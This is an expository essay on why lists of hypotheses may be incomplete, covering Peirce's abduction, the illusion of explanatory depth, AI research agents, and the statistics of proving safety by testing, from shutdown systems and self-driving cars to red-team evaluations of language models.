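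Even a logically exhaustive list of hypotheses can need changing. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of human origins. Researchers used to argue over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and spread, or evolved in several regions and interbred with older populations. "In Africa only, elsewhere only, both or neither" covers every possibility. But as genetic data accumulated, the debate moved to how much each archaic population had contributed to each group of modern humans, and the old list did not distinguish between different contributions. The paper also notes that Bayes' rule can't bring in a newly conceived theory, because nobody had any conditional probabilities for it beforehand.

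### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for forming a hypothesis that would explain something. He separated it from deduction, which works out what the hypothesis implies, and induction, which tests those implications. In lectures he gave in 1903, he described it roughly like this:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
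- If A were true, C would be unsurprising.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Philosophers often illustrate this with Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital. In 1846 about 11 per cent of mothers died in the hospital's first maternity clinic, compared with under 3 per cent in the second. Semmelweis rejected several explanations, including overcrowding and fright at the priest who walked through the ward to give the last rites. Then a colleague died with similar symptoms after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Medical students came to the first clinic from the dissecting room, while the second clinic trained midwives, who did no autopsies. If matter from corpses caused childbed fever, the difference between the clinics would be unsurprising. In 1847 Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths in the first clinic fell to about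 the level of the second.

Peirce concludes only that A deserves a test, and he recommended starting with hypotheses that are easy to test, as this one was. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the pattern can't be where a hypothesis comes from, since A already appears in the second line. It describes how someone decides that an idea they already have is worth pursuing. Peirce thought that people must have some instinct for guessing, because otherwise they would almost never hit on the truth among so many possible hypotheses. He may have been right, but this is not a method that anyone can follow. Semmelweis got his idea from a friend's accident.

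Inference to the best explanation, which Gilbert Harman named in 1965, goes further. A person compares the available explanations and concludes that the best one is true, or probably true. Semmelweis could draw this conclusion after the hand-washing worked. Many writers now also call this "abduction", which is confusing because Peirce's abduction can introduce a new hypothesis, whereas inference to the best explanation chooses among existing ones.

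### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Ranking explanations shows only which one is best. Before believing it, a person also needs a reason to think that the truth is among the explanations ranked.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts a limit on how far elimination can go without such a reason. Suppose there is probably a theory nobody has thought of that is at least as plausible as the best one available. The catch-all hypothesis then deserves at least as much probability as the best theory. If the evidence eliminates all the other listed theories but doesn't count against the catch-all, the probability of the best theory H becomes

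P(H) / [P(H) + P(catch-all)],

which can't exceed one half. For example, if the best theory and the catch-all start at 30 per cent each and the evidence eliminates rivals worth the other 40 per cent, the best theory ends up at 50 per cent.

Peter Lipton gave the main reply to van Fraassen's objection in 1993. Van Fraassen allows that scientists may be good at ranking explanations. But they rank them using background theories, and they would rank badly if those theories were mostly false. Semmelweis, for instance, relied on what he knew about anatomy and how infections progress after a wound. Scientists accepted many such theories because they were the best explanations of earlier evidence. So if scientists rank reliably, the truth must often have been among the explanations they had considered.

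This is a good answer to anyone who grants that scientists rank explanations reliably, but scientists can rank familiar explanations correctly using a false background theory. For example, engineers can use Newton's physics to decide why a bridge fell. Its success with bridges is weak evidence that physicists have thought of the right theory of gravity.

Lipton also suggested that scientists could rank a theory against its own negation, since one of the two must be true. But the negation is a catch-all hypothesis, and Salmon objected that nobody can work out how probable the evidence would be if a catch-all were true.

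Semmelweis's own hypotheses were a bad lot, because none of them involved bacteria. In the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1966 account, Semmelweis and his colleagues examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only ordinary handwashing, twelve other women. Eleven of the twelve died of childbed fever. No corpse was involved, so Semmelweis widened his hypothesis to include decaying matter from living bodies. Chlorinated lime kills bacteria, so his explanation was close enough to the truth to save lives, but it was much less use for working out why some women fell ill when everyone had washed.

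### Finding the gap by trying to explain

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case for explanation partly on a remark by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues that "explanations may highlight an incompleteness". Each step in an account of a mechanism has to lead to the next. The food inspector assumed that a positive strip meant an infected dish. If she had tried to explain how salmonella turns a strip positive, she might have said that bacteria reach the strip, something on it reacts with them, and the colour changes. That would have made it easier to ask what else could set off the reaction. If she couldn't describe the reaction at all, that would have been a warning that she was relying on a step she didn't understand.

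Most people have many such gaps. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, patchy and often inconsistent, and says that most people overestimate how much they understand. He mentions recent views that scientists may not be so different.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure:

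1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale for how well they understood something, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them worked, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required a correct understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
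5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta. This comparison matters because a general loss of confidence from answering hard questions, or from giving a rating twice, should have affected all four kinds of knowledge.

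Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied how awareness of the illusion develops in 144 children from kindergarten to fourth grade. They say that adults recognise it by giving explanations.

These experiments measure how far people's confidence falls, so they are good evidence that explaining makes people notice a gap in their understanding, but weaker evidence that people notice which step is missing. Somebody also already knows how a zip works, so a book could fill the gap in a participant's knowledge. The same was true of the inspector's gap if the maker of the strips knew what else could turn them positive. When nobody knows the missing step, trying to explain can at most show where to look.

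Looking up the answer may also make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may think they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or AI system. They may also mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete because most things have several causes. He uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A short circuit, for example, can't burn a house down by itself, because a fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. The short circuit is a necessary part of that combination, but other combinations, such as a dropped match and dry curtains, can also cause a fire. The explanation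 "the short circuit caused the fire" leaves out the rest of the combination and the other ways a house can burn.

Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before they collect data. A formal model makes vague steps harder to overlook. If the inspector wrote a program to simulate her strips, she would have to enter the probability that a clean dish tests positive. She had been assuming it was zero, and typing the zero might make her question it, but the program would run even if she didn't.

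### When explaining helps people find a rule

To find a missing hypothesis, people need to notice a gap and think of something new. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested whether explaining helps with this. They showed people eight cartoon robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so people could use body shape to classify six of the eight correctly. They could classify all eight by their feet, which were pointy on glorps and flat on drents, but this pattern was hard to see because the exact shape of the feet differed on every robot.

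The foot rule is a small example of changing the space. A computer program with a table of each robot's colours, body shape and the name of its foot shape could learn which four foot shapes belonged to glorps. But it would have no answer for a robot with a ninth shape, because the table has no entry for "pointy". Williams and Lombrozo therefore also asked people to sort robots with new foot shapes, to see whether they had found the general rule or only memorised particular feet.

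In the first experiment, 150 people looked at each robot for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and half typed a description of it. Two further experiments compared explaining with thinking aloud and with studying the robots freely. The table shows how many people reported the foot rule afterwards.

| Explaining compared with | Explainers who found the foot rule | Others who found it |
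|---|---|---|
| Describing | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Free study | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

People who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, so explaining didn't work by drawing attention to the feet. The describers tended to name particular shapes, such as triangles, while the explainers used more general words. The describers also remembered the typical robots better.

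Noticing an exception wasn't enough to find the foot rule either. Williams and Lombrozo asked some participants in the second experiment how many robots of each kind had square or round bodies. About two-thirds of those asked who had been thinking aloud knew that the body rule had exceptions, but only 16 of all 120 people who thought aloud found the foot rule. People who explained the two robots that broke the body rule found the foot rule slightly more often than people who explained two ordinary robots (26 of 60 versus 22 of 60), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

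In the free-study group, 23 of the 60 people said afterwards that they had been trying to explain the categories anyway. Five of them found the foot rule, compared with 3 of the other 37. This fits the idea that explaining helps, but finding a rule may also have made people more likely to remember their efforts as explaining.

Explaining could help people think of the right hypothesis or recognise it once they have thought of it. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes an experiment that measured these effects separately in another category-learning task. It found that explaining helps people generate hypotheses, which matters most when the right one is not among those already being considered.

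This is encouraging, but most of the explainers still missed the foot rule. The researchers had also made sure there was a rule to find. It could be stated in ordinary words like "pointy", whereas Semmelweis's contemporaries had no ordinary word for what was on their hands.

### When explaining leads people to a false rule

Williams and Lombrozo argued that explaining helps because a good explanation shows that something is an instance of a general pattern, so people who try to explain look for broad patterns. They recognised that looking for broad patterns could do harm when data are scarce or there is no real pattern, and suggested that elaborate conspiracy theories might be an example.

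In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder confirmed that explaining can impair learning by leading people to overgeneralise from patterns that have exceptions. They found this in two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people. An earlier paper by the same three, *Why does explaining help learning?*, reports an experiment in which explaining helped or hindered learning depending on whether the material had the kind of structure that explainers look for.

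Suppose the inspector finds ten infected dishes, eight of which contain egg. If she tries to explain them all at once, she may blame the eggs and treat the other two dishes as flukes. If she only records what was in each dish, she is more likely to remember that two had no egg, which might lead her to suspect the cook. She can't know beforehand which approach suits her case, because she is still trying to find out whether all ten share a single cause.

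An explanation that accounts for everything seen so far is a hypothesis to test on new cases, much as Peirce recommended. The experimenters could test it on a few more robots for which they already knew the correct answers, but an inspector has to find new evidence herself.

### AI systems on closed and open questions

AI systems now produce hypotheses too, and these are easiest to check when someone has specified in advance what counts as success. In a sense, every hypothesis already belongs to a defined space. For example, there are finitely many English texts of up to a thousand words, and one of them describes the germ theory of disease. But a computer that printed them all would be useless without some way to recognise the right one.

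In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

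Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one with a proof and one with a counterexample. The other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, and all its attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions from people and from other AI systems, many of them among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

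These problems are hard even though they are completely specified. The complete specification made failures easy to discard, because a single correct proof settles a conjecture however many attempts fail. This holds only if the Lean statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians care about. AI tools wrote 18 of the statements, and Bloom checked those against the originals. Making a proof fully checkable can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

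People choose what to measure in a laboratory, but the result doesn't depend on whether a reader finds the hypothesis convincing. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, reported that its system Robin had looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away more debris and proposed drugs that might do it. Human researchers tested the drugs on cells, and Robin used the results to suggest more drugs. Ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, increased the clearance in cell cultures, although that doesn't show that it helps patients.

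Google's "AI co-scientist", also announced in 2025, suggested that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses. Researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed this in the laboratory but had not yet published it. They had chosen the question, and their earlier publications contained much of what was needed to answer it. Both systems seem to have combined known drugs, cells and viruses in new ways, which is closer to searching a very large space than to changing it.

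Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied questions with no such test. They gave AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike the data it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

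The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed even though, according to the authors, their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents abandoned these ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind would. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". This is the error that van Fraassen warned about, except that the agent treated its list as complete after rejecting everything on it.

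AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but kept the same approach. Each used less than half of its budget for the model.

This study is very small, covering two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. One of the five runs repeated a question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study is hard to compare directly with the Erdős benchmark, which used mostly different models and a different kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the Erdős conjectures either, so the two studies don't show that open questions are harder for AI systems than closed ones.

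They do show how much harder extra attempts are to use on an open question. Epoch AI could spend $220,000 on Astra's attempts and let a program pick out the correct proofs. To do the same with research papers, Kirgis and colleagues would need an automatic reviewer that reliably recognised good work. In their study, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Since both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether it had recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

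## How much safety can tests establish when conditions and failures are specified?

Suppose a chemical plant has an automatic shutdown system, and engineers want to know how often it would fail when needed. Testing can answer this well if the problem is closed. The engineers must know the system's operational profile, which is the distribution of conditions and inputs it will encounter in use, and draw their test cases from it. The tests must be independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. The engineers also need a reliable test oracle, the rule or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In this example, the oracle only has to check whether the valves close in time.

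### No failures in n tests

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need enough tests that a system this bad would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

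Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n must be about 3/p. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

If one test fails, they need about 47,400 tests to support the same claim. They would probably also repair the fault, and then they can't continue the earlier count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

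*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 different shutdown systems, of which 990 fail once in 10,000 demands on average and 10 never fail. After 30,000 tests each, about 50 of the bad systems and all 10 of the good ones have a clean record, so about five out of six systems that passed are bad.

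### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety targets are much stricter, such as the common requirement in civil aviation of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not unreasonably cautious. But demonstrating it with the zero-failure bound would take about 3 billion hours of testing, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

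Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

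They found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

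Extrapolating from the faults already fixed may not save engineers any time. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

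Engineers could also build two shutdown systems and rely on either one working. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Engineers could test each system 30,000 times and multiply the two failure rates. But both papers warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on 1 per cent of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each system still fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but they fail together once in a million, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

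These results limit how much reliability people can demonstrate, but they don't prevent engineers from building more reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the Bell system, which reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They thought engineers might achieve extremely high reliability in complex software but would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

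They therefore suggested designing plants and vehicles so that nobody has to rely on such software. Under the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is about the rate that 30,000 tests without a failure can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of systems, but notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

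### Miles without a death

Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, but testing them on the road is slow. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

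That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. If its cars had the same death rate as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling their cars.

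Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, has now driven about as many miles as their calculation required. It reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). It reached that total by carrying passengers in thousands of cars, so the public was riding in them before the tests were finished.

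These miles also included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes an incident in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it. With one death counted, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers all American roads, while Waymo has driven mainly in cities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

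The evidence on injuries is much better because injuries are more common. El Español reports that Waymo had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself and raised the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. But Clubic reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a similar reduction, 81 per cent, over 50 million of Waymo's miles.

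A record with no serious crashes can show very little if the distance is short. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which Waymo would have expected human drivers to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that Waymo had none. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of having no such crashes.

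### Harmful answers from language models

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bounds to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from language models. To rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 299 prompts without a harmful answer. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, produces a harmful answer, testers can conclude with the same confidence that the harm rate on similar prompts is below about 0.57 per cent. That still allows about 5,700 harmful answers per million such prompts.

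Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result supports a lower harm rate. If a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, 520 clean answers are about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. A result with one harmful answer would still favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce about five on average. But if the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the clean result is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. For rates below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean answers could not double the odds that the true rate is half as high.

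Better tests can provide more evidence than larger ones. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they fail against a new model, the odds that it is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need to produce about 4,400 answers, all harmless, to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05 per cent over one of 0.1 per cent. The attackers' success rates are invented, though, and to measure real ones a team would need models it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

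It is also easy to overcount tests of language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers a prompt harmfully one time in 50, a tester who tries the prompt once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that taking only a few samples per prompt can make a model look much safer than it is, and recommends sampling each prompt many times.

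However, testers learn little about other prompts from repeated answers to one prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. If a model's failures depend mostly on the prompt, the uncertainty about its overall failure rate is closer to that of 90 tests than 9,000. Treating the answers as 9,000 independent tests would be similar to the food inspector's mistake of treating dishes from the same batch as independent.

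Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by making claims about one prompt at a time. They also calculate a minimum rate of harm for a prompt by searching for harmful answers and adding up the probabilities the model gives them. The true rate can't be lower than this total. This method can show that a model is too dangerous, but finding few harmful answers does not show that it is safe.

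Developers may also want to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer and extrapolating to the much larger number of queries a model will receive in use. The forecast depends on past queries being representative of future ones, and the paper expresses hope that this is true for many kinds of risk.

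### Adding earlier evidence

The calculations so far have used only test results. Engineers usually have other knowledge, and a Bayesian analysis lets them include it as a prior.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with almost no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for a million. In a simple version of the model, prior knowledge counts as extra hours of failure-free testing. To have an even chance of a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer must start with prior knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test contributes almost nothing.

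Such a strong belief is hard to justify. Suppose a company has used the same methods to build ten earlier systems, and all ten met the target. An observer who began with no opinion about the company's methods would give the next system a probability of 11/12 of meeting the target, by the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) for n successes. That leaves about an 8 per cent chance of missing it, even if the new system is similar to the old ones.

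A full Bayesian analysis also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such detailed opinions. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

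Suppose the plant's engineers want to be 95 per cent confident that their shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Before testing, they are 80 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. The method assumes that if they are right, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst their statement allows. If they are wrong, it assumes that the rate is only just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n clean tests, their confidence is at least

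θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where θ is their prior confidence, g is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many clean tests they need.

| Prior confidence in 1 failure in 100,000 or better | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the method requires slightly more tests than the zero-failure bound, which uses no prior. At 95 per cent, the engineers already have the confidence they want, so the conclusion depends on whether they can justify that prior. If their only prior claim is 80 per cent confidence that the system meets the 1 in 10,000 target itself, tests without failures never raise the guaranteed confidence above 80 per cent. This is because the least favourable prior puts the good and bad systems on either side of the target, too close together for any number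 of tests to separate them.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the road testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible distance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews further work on cars whose software changes and describes a plan for staged deployment, in which a company begins with a small fleet and expands it as safe driving accumulates. This limits the harm if the prior was too optimistic, but it exposes some passengers and pedestrians to risk while the cars are still being tested.

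### Estimating unseen types of failure

Test results can also help estimate the chance of a type of failure that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces to his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. Suppose testers run a program 10,000 times and see 12 types of failure exactly once each. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next run shows a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of runs, which gives 12/10,000.

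If we shuffled the 10,000 runs, the last one would show a type of failure absent from all the others only if it were one of those 12 runs, so the chance is 12 in 10,000. If the next run comes from the same process, its chance of showing a new type should be about the same. A type that appeared 50 times doesn't add to the estimate, because the other 49 runs would already have revealed it.

A related method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a longer test would find. If the testers had found 12 types once, 5 types twice and 2 types three times, they could expect another 10,000 runs to reveal about 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes both methods.

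Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the paths they take through its code. After 12 hours of one test, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. Since an undiscovered crash would lie on a new path, this is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate applies to an attacker only if the attacker's resources and methods are no better than the tester's. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that were too rare in its data.

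The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed margin of error for it, however the types are distributed. For 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points either side, more than 40 times the estimate of 0.12 per cent. The actual error is probably much smaller, since a count of 12 typically varies by three or four. If every run succeeds, the estimate is zero, and the testers should instead use the zero-failure bound, which puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000.

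The estimate also depends on how the testers define a type. If they classify all 12 failures as "the program responds too slowly", they have seen one type 12 times and the estimate drops to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) faces the same choice when it groups pieces of text. Its method counts paraphrases as separate types, which increases the number of types that appear only once and so raises the estimate.

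The Good–Turing estimate is a reason not to separate quantifiable uncertainty too sharply from incomplete specification because, like the record of dam failures, it quantifies part of the catch-all hypothesis. But the estimate holds only while the program runs under the same conditions as in the tests and the oracle recognises the new failures.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

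Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof, which can cover every input even when there are too many to test, as in the earlier example of thirty road conditions. Suppose the shutdown program must order the valves to close whenever the pressure reading exceeds 10 bar. If its code compares each reading with 10 and sends the order whenever the reading is higher, someone can prove that the program meets this requirement for every possible reading.

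The proof applies only to the property somebody wrote down. It can't show that 10 bar is the right limit or that the sensor works. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a deeper problem than mistakes in proofs, which better tools could reduce. In 1993 they could not name any application small and well understood enough for proofs to give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since verified some substantial programs. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification.

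Verification is harder for machine learning because people often can't express the property they want mathematically. Nazeri and colleagues report considerable progress with some simpler neural networks, but say that existing methods don't readily apply to large language models, which have too many possible inputs and outputs. In their work, a classifier or a human moderator decides which answers are harmful, so their guarantees depend on that judgement.

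Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way for engineers to combine a proof with test results, by assuming that the system fails whenever one of the proof's assumptions is false. If a proof shows that the shutdown program works whenever the pressure sensor is accurate, and tests show that the sensor is accurate on at least 99.99 per cent of demands, the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. But the true failure rate could be much higher if the proof also depends on an unstated assumption that the valves have power.

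## Can tests find the failures that nobody listed?

To estimate a failure rate from 30,000 tests with no observed failures, the engineers at the chemical plant had to assume that the tests matched the operational profile, that they were independent and that the oracle recognised every failure. The test results usually look the same even if one of these assumptions is false.

Suppose 1 per cent of real demands come during a power cut, but the engineers only tested the system with the power on. They can still show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands when the power is on. But if it always fails in a power cut, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 100. Another 30,000 tests with the power on would make the engineers' estimate more precise without uncovering the failures that happen in a power cut.

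### Conditions the test left out

In machine learning, a test can also fail to distinguish between many different systems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. That test uses examples drawn at random from the same data as the training examples, so it covers only the conditions in that data.

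One of their examples is an epidemic. At the start, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. A forecaster can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The standard equations predict that about 4.5 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. Even if the equations are exactly right, a forecaster could not use any test on the early data to determine which pair of values is correct.

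D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All 50 used the same standard design, ResNet-50, and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. The researchers then tested them on ordinary photographs, digitally altered ones, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

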